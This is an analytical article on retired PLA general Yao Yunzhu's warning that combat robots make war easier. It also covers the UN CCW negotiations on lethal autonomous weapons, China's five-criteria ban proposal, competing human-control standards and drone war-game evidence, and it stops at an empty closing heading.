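# Yao Yunzhu on lethal autonomous weapons and international norms for military AI

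## Who is Yao Yunzhu, and what is the dispute over autonomous weapons?

Yao Yunzhu is a retired major general of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, and a specialist in nuclear policy, arms control and military relations between China and the United States. She has spoken briefly in public about artificial intelligence in war. At a security conference in Beijing in 2019, she warned that machines that spare soldiers' lives may also make war easier. Her warning relates to a dispute that governments have had at the United Nations since 2014 over weapons that choose and attack their own targets. Many governments want a treaty to ban or restrict these weapons, but others, including Russia and the United States, argue that the existing laws of war are sufficient.

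### Yao's career and standing

Yao joined the PLA in 1970 and worked as a squad leader, staff officer, translator, instructor and researcher, according to *YAO Yunzhu*, a profile from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). She took a master's degree in English language and literature in 1988 and a doctorate in military science at the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences in 1998. She also knows Western institutions first-hand from stays at the School of Oriental and African Studies in London (1995–96), in the United States on an Eisenhower exchange (1999) and at Harvard (2009–10). She sat in the National People's Congress, China's legislature, from 2003 to 2007.

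At the academy, Yao headed the Center on China-American Defense Relations. Huang's report on the 2019 conference, *Xiangshan Forum in Beijing asks whether military AI will make war more acceptable*, still listed her as director. IISS, Peking University's *YAO Yunzhu* (2025) lists her as director emeritus and as senior consultant to the secretariat of the Beijing Xiangshan Forum, where she made the 2019 remarks. Another Tsinghua profile, CISS, Tsinghua University's *Yao Yunzhu*, also lists her as a member of the centre's academic committee.

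As a retired officer, Yao does not negotiate for China and can voice a worry without committing Beijing to anything, so she probably has more freedom than a serving official. But she still works within Chinese institutions, and the academy has a stake in the subject. Its tasks include making sure that PLA doctrine takes full advantage of AI and autonomous systems, according to *Artificial Intelligence Technology and China's Defense System*. Her remarks are best read as the opinion of a well-informed insider, not as a statement of policy, and a difference of emphasis between her and a Chinese diplomat is not evidence of a split.

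Yao's affiliations do not make her responsible for what her colleagues write. *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), a glossary of military AI from CISS at Tsinghua University, lists 14 members of its working group, and Yao is not one of them.

### What counts as a lethal autonomous weapon

Once activated, a lethal autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. States dispute the exact definition.

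A remotely piloted drone is unmanned but not autonomous, because a pilot at a control station flies it and decides when to fire. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015), a primer for the Center for a New American Security, stresses that a person controls any use of weapons from such an aircraft at all times. Different software could make the same airframe autonomous, so diplomats pay more attention to who selects and engages the target than to the vehicle.

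A ship's defensive gun is harder to categorise. An incoming missile may leave the crew too little time to react, so they set the rules of engagement in advance, switch the system on and let it fire at whatever its sensors classify as a threat. They supervise it and can turn it off, but nobody approves each shot. Horowitz and Scharre count at least 30 countries with such automatic defences, including China and the United States, and note that the systems have been around for decades without much argument about their legality. It helps that the gun guards one place against a short list of threats, and that someone can stop it. Mistakes still happen. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, the American Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft and killed the pilots.

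People do even less with a munition that searches for its own target. The operator gives it a description of what to attack, such as a type of radar or armoured vehicle, and launches it towards an area. The munition flies until its sensors find a match. The operator knows what sort of object it will hit, but not which one, or exactly where and when. Nobody can recall a "fire-and-forget" missile after launch either, but a person has already picked its target.

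In September 2023, the UN's disarmament office wrote that there was no internationally agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems, or LAWS (UNODA 2023). Diplomats have since come closer to one. Their December 2025 draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". A weapon still meets this definition if a human has set the parameters of its target, so munitions that search for their targets are included. According to the United Nations transcript of the September 2026 session, delegations asked how the definition treats a "specific group of targets". The answer was that the phrase means a group that the personnel themselves have determined, such as a particular formation. A weapon falls under the definition if personnel give it only a category of target and it determines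 which objects in that category to attack.

Nearly 130 countries agreed on a text that month, Geo News reported in *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). It is less clear how much they agreed on. The legal blog EJIL: Talk! headed its analysis, *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), with the question "Consensus Without Agreement?" Read literally, the December 2025 wording arguably covers both the ship's gun and the searching munition, and few governments want to give up the gun. The argument therefore moves from how to define the weapon to how much control people keep over it.

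### Meaningful human control

Meaningful human control is the proposed requirement that people keep enough understanding of and influence over a weapon's use of force to be responsible for it. The phrase comes from Article 36, a British non-profit group, which used it in a 2013 paper on British policy. The group set three conditions, which Horowitz and Scharre list:

- the people planning and carrying out an attack have adequate information about the target, its surroundings and the weapon's effects;
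- a person starts the attack by a positive action;
- those who assess the information and execute the attack are accountable for the outcome.

The word "meaningful" is meant to exclude cases in which, for example, someone sits in a room and presses a button that fires a weapon whenever a light bulb goes on. That person fires every shot but knows nothing about what the shots will hit.

In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, another group in the debate over how much humans must know about an attack, asked for full awareness of the target area, time to deliberate and a means of quickly calling off the attack. Horowitz and Scharre reply that commanders have lacked full awareness since at least the catapult, and that nobody could ever call back a thrown rock. A standard that would rule out even these weapons doesn't identify what is new about autonomy. They ask instead that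 operators make informed, conscious decisions, that they know enough to judge whether an attack is lawful, and that testing and training keep the weapon under effective control. Their objection to the stricter wording is a good one, but because they derive their looser standard from the way armies already fight, it will tend to permit most of what armies already do.

People also disagree about the legal role of meaningful human control. Some see it as a way to make sure that weapons comply with the existing laws of war. Others want it as an additional rule, so that a weapon without it would be illegal even if the weapon complied perfectly with existing law. Part of their case is the "accountability gap", the possibility that when a malfunctioning weapon strikes the wrong people, no human chose that target and no human is accountable for the strike. Article 36's *Critical Commentary on the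 “Guiding Principles”* (2019) describes the problem more precisely. It says that a chain of command can always name an accountable officer, and warns of the danger that armies will authorise weapons with so much scope for action that this officer, though formally accountable, could not reasonably be responsible for what happened.

The term is still loosely defined. Holland Michel (2026), in *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, complains that some take it to mean that a person fires the weapon, while others think an engineer exercises control by writing targeting code long before the battle. The glossary from CISS at Tsinghua University describes it as a scholars' term with no official military standing, and defines it as human confirmation at critical points, including just before a strike. Read literally, that definition would rule out automatic defensive guns, which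 China has. By March 2026 negotiators had moved to "context appropriate human judgment and control", a phrase ThePrint quotes from their draft. It combines "control", the word most states prefer, with "judgment", the word the United States prefers.

### How the UN talks work

Diplomats hold these talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty that 128 countries have ratified. Its parties restrict particular weapons through separate protocols. There are five so far, including one that bans blinding lasers, and a treaty on autonomous weapons could become another.

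The Group of Governmental Experts, which has met since 2017, does the detailed work. Every party to the convention belongs to it, and other states, international organisations, campaigners and academics may attend, as UNODA's *Meetings of the Group of Governmental Experts* explains. The group makes recommendations to the parties, who make the decisions at their annual meetings and at periodic review conferences. The group and the parties both work by consensus, so a text passes only if no state objects. One government can therefore stop negotiations from opening or block their result.

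At the November 2026 review conference, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, writes Løvold (2026) in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Russia would not accept the word "negotiate". On the last night the majority gave up the word "protocol", then "prohibitions and restrictions", and finally, at about 3:30 a.m., "negotiate". The parties agreed instead to "elaborate" an instrument and left its legal force open. Løvold publishes with Lex International, an advocacy group whose founder has criticised the outcome, but a news agency account published by ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), reports the same result.

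Governments put up with the veto because it keeps the states best able to build autonomous weapons in the talks, and those are the states whose restraint matters most. Governments that want a treaty could make one elsewhere, as they did with cluster munitions in 2008, but it would not bind the countries that stayed out. In *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a survey of the 2019 talks, Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin add a practical obstacle: a separate process needs a state to lead it and pay for it, and none was in sight at the time.

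The talks moved slowly at first. UNODA's *Timeline of LAWS in the CCW* starts in 2013, when a report from Christof Heyns, the UN investigator on unlawful killings, prompted the parties to schedule informal meetings, which they held in 2014, 2015 and 2016. At the end of 2016, a review conference created the expert group, which met for five days in 2017. The group affirmed ten guiding principles in 2018 and added an eleventh, on human-machine interaction, in 2019. The parties adopted all eleven that November.

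Under the principles, international humanitarian law (the part of the laws of war that protects civilians and limits methods of fighting) applies fully to autonomous weapons. Humans remain responsible for decisions to use them, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. States should weigh the risk that terrorists acquire the weapons, and regulation should not hamper peaceful technology. The advocacy group Article 36 argued that states gave up nothing by affirming that humanitarian law applies, since no state had ever claimed otherwise, and that the new principle on human-machine interaction was useful only as a placeholder for future work.

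Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin record that in 2019 the American delegation had "human control" removed from the group's final report as a stand-alone phrase, over protests from Brazil and Costa Rica. India wanted to define the weapons by their ability to learn or to reset their own mission, which Costa Rica and Peru thought too narrow. France and Germany proposed a political declaration, many other states wanted a treaty, and Australia, Israel, Russia and the United States saw no need for new law. Almost every state asked for 30 days of meetings over the next two years. Only Russia insisted on 20, citing the convention's finances, and the parties agreed on between 20 and 30.

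Yao spoke at the Xiangshan Forum in October 2019, a few weeks before the parties adopted the principles. She was worried about the threshold for war, the level of losses and risk below which leaders are willing to use force. None of the eleven principles addresses this threshold, and they deal almost entirely with how states develop and use these weapons.

### Steps short of a treaty

Robin Geiss, the head of the UN's disarmament research institute, said at Tsinghua in 2026 that a global convention remained unlikely in the short term and that governments and industry should turn to pragmatic dialogue, according to Yang's report from Beijing. Two tools for such dialogue matter for China and the United States.

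A confidence-building measure is a step, such as a notification, a hotline or a rule of conduct, that lowers the risk of misjudgement without limiting arsenals. Two navies might agree to warn each other before they test unmanned vessels near a disputed coast. Both would keep all their vessels but be less likely to mistake a test for an attack. Such measures are easier to accept than a ban because they require states to give up little military power, but for the same reason they don't stop either side from building more weapons.

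Track II dialogues are unofficial talks between scholars, retired officers and former officials of different countries, who can try out ideas that a diplomat could not raise without seeming to make an offer. Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025) was a similar but public event, a January webinar in which two fellows of the Tsinghua centre joined a panel on AI and relations between the United States and China. Yao also takes part in unofficial exchanges, and her biography appears on the Asan Institute's *Asan Plenum*, the page for a South Korean think tank's conference. People in her position can explain each side's fears to the other and bring suggestions home, but they cannot commit a government to anything. Where the talks are private, outsiders may never learn what was said.

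## What has Yao said about AI in war, and is the argument sound?

Yao's known comments on military AI are a few sentences she spoke at the Beijing Xiangshan Forum in October 2019, which Huang reported. She said AI has many uses in war, such as making weapons more precise and speeding up decisions. She then said that robots that fight in place of people might make war "more acceptable" because they prevent casualties, "but in the same way it also makes war easier".

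The important words are "in the same way", which tie the drawback of AI to its benefit. Yao worries that war becomes easier because the machines save lives. Better engineering won't remove this problem, since a robot that protected soldiers perfectly would be the most tempting one to use.

Yao's wording is more careful than Huang's. In Huang's paraphrase, AI is already making conflicts more likely, but Yao's own sentence starts with "if" and concerns only machines that replace people in combat. Her phrase "robots or machines" isn't limited to weapons that choose their own targets and would include a remotely piloted drone. Requiring meaningful human control therefore wouldn't resolve her worry, because an operator in a bunker can approve every strike without being in danger.

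Other public remarks by Yao on AI in war are hard to find in English or Chinese, although Chinese state media may have carried some. Her profile from CISS, Tsinghua University does not list AI among her research fields. It is unclear from the 2019 remarks whether she supports a ban on lethal autonomous weapons or what standard of human control she would accept, and she may have changed her mind since. In the sentences Huang quotes, she does not explain why fewer casualties should make war easier, so any fuller version of her argument is partly a reconstruction.

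### From fewer casualties to a lower threshold

The reasoning is probably that leaders hesitate to use force in large part because their own soldiers may die, which can turn the public against whoever ordered the fighting. Machines reduce those deaths and therefore the political risk, so leaders may fight over things they would previously have let go.

For example, suppose a government values a disputed island at 10 units. It expects a war to bring losses of 4 units in money and equipment and 8 in political damage from casualties. The total of 12 exceeds the island's value, so the government does not go to war. If machines reduce the political damage to 1, the total falls to 5 and the war looks worthwhile, although the island's value and the dispute are unchanged.

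Many scholars reason in this way. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, write that machine learning already lets armies replace soldiers with autonomous weapons in many roles, which lowers the human cost of waging war "and thus political cost". In the year Yao spoke, the Chinese scholar Huang Zhong (2019) applied the argument to Western states, predicting in *人工智能与未来十年的国际关系*, an article on AI and the next decade of international relations, that AI would make them more willing to attack small and medium-sized countries. Yao named no country in the remarks that survive.

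One of the argument's weak points is that casualties may matter less than it assumes. In some studies of public opinion, people cared more about a war's aims and chances of success than about the number of dead. If so, robots would do little to make a pointless or hopeless war popular.

The enemy can also buy machines, and a defender with robots loses fewer people by resisting and can hold out for longer, which makes attacking less attractive. Jia and Wang (2020) take a similar view in *人工智能技术对战争形态的影响及其战略意义*, an article on how AI changes the form of war. They expect AI to make uncrewed units cheaper, forces more dispersed and harder to destroy, and decisions faster. They think this strengthens the great powers' conventional deterrents, leaves nuclear deterrence intact and helps to preserve a fragile balance. Their view is compatible with Huang Zhong's, because the threshold could fall for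 a strong state that faces a weak one and stay roughly where it is between China and the United States. Yao's remark is too short to show which of these situations she had in mind.

The argument may also count against things few people oppose. Body armour and field hospitals save soldiers' lives too, and presumably make war a little easier to contemplate, yet hardly anyone would take them away. Robots may differ only in degree, because they can remove the danger that armour reduces. Even so, the argument implies at most that if fear of casualties no longer restrains leaders, something else has to, such as a legislature's vote or an agreement with the other side. It doesn't establish that armies should keep people in harm's way.

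### Do machines make it easier to start a fight?

"Easier" could mean that leaders start more fights, or that fights escalate more readily once they have begun. Either can be true without the other. A government might be quicker to send a drone across a border but slower to retaliate if the drone is lost. Yao's words better fit the claim about starting fights, which is also the one the evidence supports.

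Most of this evidence concerns remotely piloted drones. Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, cites studies in which American presidents, national security officials and members of the public were more willing to send drones than crewed aircraft. He describes an emerging consensus among scholars of drones that they make conflicts more likely to start. Money may play a part, since a Predator drone cost just over $4 million and a crewed aircraft with similar abilities $17 million, but he thinks leaders probably give more weight to lives.

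A poll at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2016 offers similar evidence. According to Stop Killer Robots' *Experts on killer robots at Davos*, 88% of the people in the room, and 55% of those who answered elsewhere, said that in an attack they would want machines, not other people's children, to protect them. The panel's experts thought this naive. The answers suggest a strong wish to spare soldiers, but the question was about defence, and someone who wants robots to repel an invasion may not want them to launch one.

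The drone studies have a similar gap. Sending an aircraft to watch a border or strike a single target is much less than starting a war, and most of the findings are about Americans. They support Yao if she meant that leaders will use force more readily in small ways. It is plausible that AI will also lead to more wars, but that claim rests largely on theory. Fewer casualties may not be the only way AI could make war more likely. In *Promise or Peril*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, McCauley (2026) starts from the premise that AI will change how leaders think about and decide on war, as well as how armies fight.

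### Do crises escalate more easily?

The best evidence on this point goes against the pessimists. Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ran war games to study what happens after one state destroys another's drone, because real cases are few and governments keep much of the detail secret.

He recruited 28 people with military experience and randomly assigned them to seven teams of three to five. Each team played the planning staff at an American air operations centre during a crisis between two fictional countries, an American ally called Dakastan and its neighbour Katunia. A Katunian missile brings down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft in Dakastan's airspace, and the wreckage falls in Katunia. Four teams learned that they had lost a Predator drone, while the other three learned that they had lost a crewed aircraft and the four people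 on board. Everything else was identical, and each team had 30 minutes to agree on a response.

All three teams that lost a crew proposed military strikes, but none of the four that lost a drone did. The drone teams preferred diplomatic protests, threats of sanctions, fighter escorts for later flights or a show of force. They also joked about the loss, and one team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator". An army colonel whose team had lost a crew said "The gloves are off", and two of the crew teams wanted to send forces into Katunia to bring back the bodies.

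Seven games is a small sample, but if the type of aircraft had made no difference and three teams were going to propose strikes anyway, chance would have put exactly those three in the crewed condition about one time in 35. Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American military officers, who read a similar story and chose a response on a five-point scale, from doing nothing to a limited airstrike. On average, they chose milder responses when the aircraft was a drone, even compared with a crewed aircraft whose pilot survived, so deaths alone don't explain the difference.

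A real test came on 20 June 2019, when Iranian forces shot down an American RQ-4 Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone worth about $130 million. Tension had been high since President Trump took the United States out of the nuclear agreement with Iran, and the incident had many of the conditions for a wider war, as The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) recounts. But no American had died, and Trump said a person on board would have made "a big, big difference". The United States responded with a cyberattack instead of an airstrike, and the crisis stopped short of war.

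Trump's explanation matches what the war-game teams said, though nobody can know what he would have done if a crew had died. Two incidents between Turkey and Russia in 2015 are closer to a direct comparison. In October, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the loss. A month later, Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

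These results are evidence against any general claim that replacing people with machines makes crises harder to contain. But the drone teams' restraint had limits: three of the four worried that a weak response would damage America's reputation, and one threatened to use force if it lost another drone. Lin-Greenberg accepts that repeated losses could provoke a stronger reaction, particularly from a state with few drones. His players were also military staff, not elected leaders, and they faced a script instead of a live opponent who could retaliate.

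### The case against Yao, and a possible reply

A critic of Yao can combine these results with her own point about precision. When a state loses only a machine, its leaders are under less pressure to retaliate and have more room to de-escalate. A more precise weapon can also destroy its target with less harm to people nearby, which leaves the other side with fewer deaths to avenge. On this view, war with machines might be more frequent but would be less terrible, and many minor clashes could be better than a few catastrophic wars.

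Yao hasn't answered this objection in any known remarks, but her reasoning allows a reply. The games and the Iranian case concern the loss of an unarmed machine, in which nobody died. When an armed machine kills people, the attacker's soldiers are safe, but the victims' government is in the same position as the three teams that had lost a crew, all of which wanted to strike back. Using machines would therefore limit escalation mainly when they fight other machines.

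Her argument also applies to precise weapons. Leaders who expect few civilian deaths have one less reason to hold back, just as they do when they expect few deaths among their own troops. A precise weapon could do less harm per use but more harm in total if a government used it more often.

Lin-Greenberg agrees with half of this. In a talk at Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, summarized in *Game of Drones*, he argued that drones make conflicts between states more frequent but less intense. He later attributed this to moral hazard, people's tendency to take more risks when they are shielded from the consequences, according to *The Remote Revolution*, Boston University's account of an event about his book. The hazard affects both sides. In another war game, he found that players were more willing to shoot down a rival's drone if they thought retaliation was unlikely.

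Whether machines produce more wars overall therefore depends on which effect is larger. Suppose two rivals have ten armed confrontations in a decade, each with a 10% chance of growing into a war, so the expected number of wars is one. If drones double the number of confrontations and halve the chance that each one escalates, the expected number is still one. If drones triple the number of confrontations and still halve that chance, it rises to 1.5. Lin-Greenberg's games were not designed to estimate either quantity for real states, so they cannot show which effect is larger, and neither can Yao's remark.

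Speed is another reason to be cautious about applying the drone results to AI. At the Shangri-La Dialogue, a defence conference in Singapore, in May 2026, the Pakistani commander Lieutenant General Nauman Zakria warned that faster cycles of observation and action could create a fog in which "a human can't evaluate the situation fast enough". He said people would then act irrationally and go to extremes (News Times, *At summit, AI dangers dwarf nuclear concerns*, 2026). Yao mentioned faster decisions in 2019, but only as one use of AI, and she didn't link them to escalation in the sentences Huang quotes.

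Zakria's concern matters for the drone evidence because the people who showed restraint had time to think. The war-game teams argued for half an hour, and several players talked their colleagues out of stronger measures. Trump, too, could consider that the Global Hawk had no crew before he chose a response. A remotely piloted aircraft allows time for such deliberation, but an autonomous weapon with permission to return fire could kill someone before anyone has decided whether a lost machine is worth fighting over.

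## What is China's position at the UN, and how do Yao's remarks compare?

China first backed a treaty on lethal autonomous weapons in 2016 and still supports one in principle, whereas the United States and Russia oppose new law. But the ban China has proposed is so narrow that it would cover few weapons militaries would want, and Chinese diplomats now want to settle definitions before they negotiate. Nothing in the public record links Yao to these government positions.

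### From a ban on use to "when the conditions are mature"

In December 2016, China told the other parties to the CCW that it supported a binding protocol on the use of lethal autonomous weapons, similar to the one on blinding lasers. *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Kania, 2018) reports that China did not repeat this support in an April 2018 position paper, which asked only for full consideration of how existing law applies. A few days later, on 13 April, its delegation announced that it wanted to negotiate a protocol "to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons systems". Campaigners in the room reported that the delegation stressed the ban was "limited to use only". On the same day, the Chinese air force published details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms.

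A ban on use alone would let states design, build and store the weapons. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 treated poison gas this way, and several governments kept large stocks for decades, partly to deter others from using it. Such a ban is easier to agree on because nobody has to inspect factories or software. But a state could start using its stock overnight, and rivals who knew that would want stocks of their own. China's 2018 offer would therefore have done little to slow an arms race.

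China next addressed military AI as a whole. The Foreign Ministry's *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021) discusses long-term risks to strategic security, governance and ethics. Li Song, the ambassador who presented the paper in Geneva, said that countries, "especially great powers, should exercise restraint in developing AI weapon systems", the South China Morning Post reported. Li also opposed using AI to seek "absolute military superiority", presumably with the United States in mind.

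China has since made its call for a protocol conditional. In its *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons* (2025), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs supported negotiating a binding instrument "when the conditions are mature". It said states should first reach consensus on how to characterise the weapons and what the rules would cover. In a paper for the CCW the following month, China (2025) called the convention the most appropriate forum and asked for "substantive progress as soon as possible", but through further discussion in the expert group.

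### The five criteria

China set out what it would ban in China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022). It proposed that states prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulate "acceptable" ones. An unacceptable weapon has five characteristics:

- lethality: it carries a payload sufficient to kill;
- full autonomy: no human intervenes in or controls any part of the task;
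- no possibility of termination: nobody can stop it once it has started;
- indiscriminate effect: it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets;
- uncontrolled evolution: it learns from its surroundings and extends its abilities further than people expect.

China had already used these five characteristics in April 2018 to define lethal autonomous weapons in general. In 2022, again using the blinding laser protocol as a model, it suggested that states could outlaw weapons with "all of the five characteristics", which would leave out any weapon that lacked one of them.

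Suppose an army launches a munition that circles over a battlefield, looks for armoured vehicles and attacks the first one it recognises. The operator doesn't choose the vehicle but can call the munition back by radio until shortly before it strikes. The munition is lethal, and if the operator never steps in, it is arguably fully autonomous. But a person can stop it, it attacks only what it takes for armoured vehicles, and its software doesn't change in flight. It has at most two of the five characteristics, so China's ban would not apply.

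If the army removes the radio, nobody can stop the munition, which gives it a third characteristic. If the army also fits a sensor so poor that the munition attacks buses as readily as tanks, it arguably has four. The ban still wouldn't apply, because the munition doesn't learn. Only a weapon that also changed its own behaviour unexpectedly would be banned, and few commanders would want one, since it might attack their own troops. The laws of war already forbid indiscriminate attacks, so the ban would mostly prohibit weapons that are illegal or useless anyway.

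A lethal, fully autonomous weapon can have or lack each of the other three characteristics, which makes eight combinations. Because of the word "all", China's rule bans only the combination with all three. If any one of the three were enough for a ban, the rule would cover seven combinations and allow only weapons that people can stop, that discriminate between targets and that don't evolve. The munition with the radio would be legal under either rule.

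The munition without the radio falls into a gap in China's scheme. China wrote that acceptable weapons are "always under human control" and that people can suspend them at any time. This munition doesn't meet that standard, but the ban doesn't cover it either. China's position would be fairly strict if states treated every weapon that is not acceptable as forbidden. But China also wrote that countries should decide on their own measures for the weapons they regulate, which would let each government judge its own weapons. China also did not explain whether people can still "suspend" a weapon after the enemy has jammed its radio link.

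Seven European countries, including France and Germany, also proposed to ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Their ban would have covered weapons "operating completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command", as the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will recorded in 2022. That would include a weapon that nobody controlled but that reliably attacked only tanks, which China's ban would not cover.

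### Three formulas for the human role

States that would not ban a weapon outright still have to say what its users must do. Campaigners and many governments ask for meaningful human control, which Article 36 ties to the conditions of information, positive action and accountability.

The United States prefers the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which comes from a 2012 Pentagon directive revised in 2023. American diplomats have told the expert group that no single level suits every weapon and situation. A commander can exercise judgment by deciding where and when to use the weapon, and need not be able to influence it after launch.

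China borrows from both sides. In the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), Gerald Mako writes that Chinese delegates have consistently told the expert group that the weapons must stay under meaningful human control. But for the weapons they would regulate, he says, they ask only for "appropriate" human involvement. Mako thinks this wording better describes a person supervising the weapon than one approving each target. The wording is looser than the definition in the Tsinghua glossary, which requires human confirmation just before a strike.

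The formulas can lead to different judgments about the same weapon. If a well-informed commander sends a munition without a radio link against a column of tanks in an empty desert, the American formula permits the attack, and Article 36's conditions probably do too, because the commander knows what the munition will find. China's standard for acceptable weapons, read literally, does not, because nobody can suspend the attack. An operator who knows almost nothing about the area below but has a working recall button would meet China's requirement that the weapon can be stopped, though China also requires compliance with humanitarian law. Article 36 would object that the operator lacks the information to take responsibility for the strike.

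An emphasis on being able to stop the weapon probably constrains the PLA little. Kania observes that Chinese military culture favours centralised command and distrusts even human subordinates who act on their own, so Chinese officers already have reasons to want an off switch. She thought they were unlikely to send fully autonomous weapons into battle, but noted that they seem fairly comfortable with humans only supervising.

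### Ambiguity or caution?

Kania's main criticism is that China can side with the countries that want a ban while its definition leaves it free to build almost any autonomous weapon. She points out that the PLA's own dictionary in 2011 defined an AI weapon much more broadly, as one that automatically pursues, distinguishes and destroys enemy targets. The munition with the radio would meet that definition but not China's 2018 Geneva definition of a lethal autonomous weapon. Kania also raises the possibility that China wants to put pressure on the armed forces of democracies, where public opinion matters more. This would fit the PLA's idea of "legal warfare", the use of law to constrain an opponent, but she has no direct evidence of the motive.

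Mako makes a similar complaint eight years later. China has not changed its five criteria, and weapons that fall outside them could still fail to tell civilians from soldiers. States that have joined the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions must review whether their new weapons are lawful, but China reveals very little about its reviews. Mako adds that other major powers are not much more open.

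China replies that definitions must come before law. It wrote in 2022 that the definition is "the key of negotiating any practical control measures". It added that because the technology also has civilian uses, broader talks would raise more objections and make agreement harder. It also argued that general prohibitions could weaken countries' legitimate defences and their right to use the technology peacefully. This concern is reasonable, because a carelessly worded ban could outlaw the ship's defensive gun.

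The reply explains why China wants a careful definition, but not why it wants one this narrow. A treaty could exempt defensive guns without also exempting every weapon that doesn't learn. China also weakened the argument about timing by proposing a category of banned weapons in its own paper while the definition was still under discussion. No one has said how to tell when conditions are "mature", so China can support a treaty indefinitely without having to negotiate one.

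Still, the charge of ambiguity applies more to the timing of China's policy than to its content. The five criteria have been public since 2018, and anyone can work out what they allow. China has also gone further than the United States and Russia by accepting that a new treaty should ban some autonomous weapons.

### How the 2026 talks ended

The expert group finished its three-year mandate on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings, and adopted its report by consensus. Its Dutch chair presented the results a few days later, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations titled *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. The states had agreed on a characterisation of the weapons, a requirement for human judgment and control, measures to reduce risks, and provisions on responsibility, but not on whether any of this should become binding.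 The group recommended that the review conference endorse the text and decide by consensus what to do next.

The text was cut considerably in the final week. Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) cites diplomats who named the United States and Russia as opponents. They said the American position had hardened over the previous six months and that Washington now wanted something closer to guidelines than a treaty, with support from Russia, India and Turkey, among others. The United States had also formally approached at least six governments to win their backing, which one diplomat saw as a sign that it was trying to reach consensus.

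At the September meeting, Austria asked for a mandate to negotiate. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions, wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion, and said that states should choose their own methods of human control. In a statement of only a few sentences, China welcomed the report and said it expected the review conference to reach "a mutually acceptable mandate". It did not say whether that mandate should be to negotiate a treaty.

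China's votes in New York have been similarly cautious. In November 2025, when a committee of the UN General Assembly called for work towards an instrument, the United States and Russia voted against and China abstained, according to the Lieber Institute article. On 29 October 2026, the committee went further and called for negotiations. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reports 163 votes in favour, 5 against and 9 abstentions. China was not among the five states that voted against, which were the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea.

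The review conference opened on 16 November. Nearly 100 countries spoke in favour of negotiating a binding ban, according to Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, but the United States and others opposed a specific mandate to do so. By Thursday evening, delegates had a draft under which the new instrument would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and add rules only "where necessary". This is close to the American view that existing law is enough. Løvold blames both the United States and Russia for weakening the text in the days before Russia's final objection.

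The parties gave themselves until 2028 to "elaborate" an instrument. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a mandate to begin drafting and "a significant step forward", while activists quoted by ABC News saw two more years of delay. The task of producing a text goes beyond the expert group's earlier mandate to formulate elements of one, but every state keeps its veto.

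Løvold and ABC News both name Russia and the United States as obstacles, and neither mentions China. This doesn't show that China wanted negotiations, because in a body that works by consensus, a government that prefers delay can keep quiet while another objects. The outcome matches what China asked for in September, a mandate that every party could accept. The expert group has now agreed on a characterisation, which meets half of China's condition for negotiating a treaty. If Chinese diplomats still say that conditions are immature, they will have to base their case on the scope of the rules.

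### Starting a war and fighting one

International law treats the decision to go to war separately from conduct in war. The UN Charter forbids states to use force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval. Humanitarian law applies once fighting has begun, and it binds both sides, whoever started it. The CCW is part of humanitarian law, so its delegates mostly discuss whether a weapon can spare civilians and who answers for its mistakes. Yao's concern in 2019 was that leaders would find it easier to start a war.

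Chinese officials knew this argument before Yao made it in public. In the April 2018 position paper, China warned that autonomous weapons would lower the threshold for war and reduce its cost to the countries that use them, but none of the paper's five criteria concerns that danger. By 2022, China listed "reducing combatant casualties" among the things military AI should achieve, alongside protecting civilians and preventing unintended escalation. Yao accepted that reducing combatant casualties was a benefit but also saw the danger in it. The two views are compatible, and may differ only because diplomats were drafting rules for weapons while Yao was commenting on war in general.

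Her concern fits more clearly in the General Assembly, which can discuss peace and security as a whole. The 2025 resolution on which China abstained lists "lowering the threshold for and escalation of conflicts" among the dangers of autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). Li Song's call for restraint by great powers is also closer to Yao's point than the five criteria are, because it concerns what governments do with their military strength. But Li was criticising states that seek superiority, whereas the temptation Yao described could affect any government with enough machines, including China's.

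China's proposed rules would do little to reduce that temptation. They would allow the munition with the radio link if it could distinguish a tank from a bus. A government could send hundreds of these munitions across a border, recall any that went astray and comply with humanitarian law in every strike, without endangering any of its own soldiers.

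## What could the United States and China realistically agree on?

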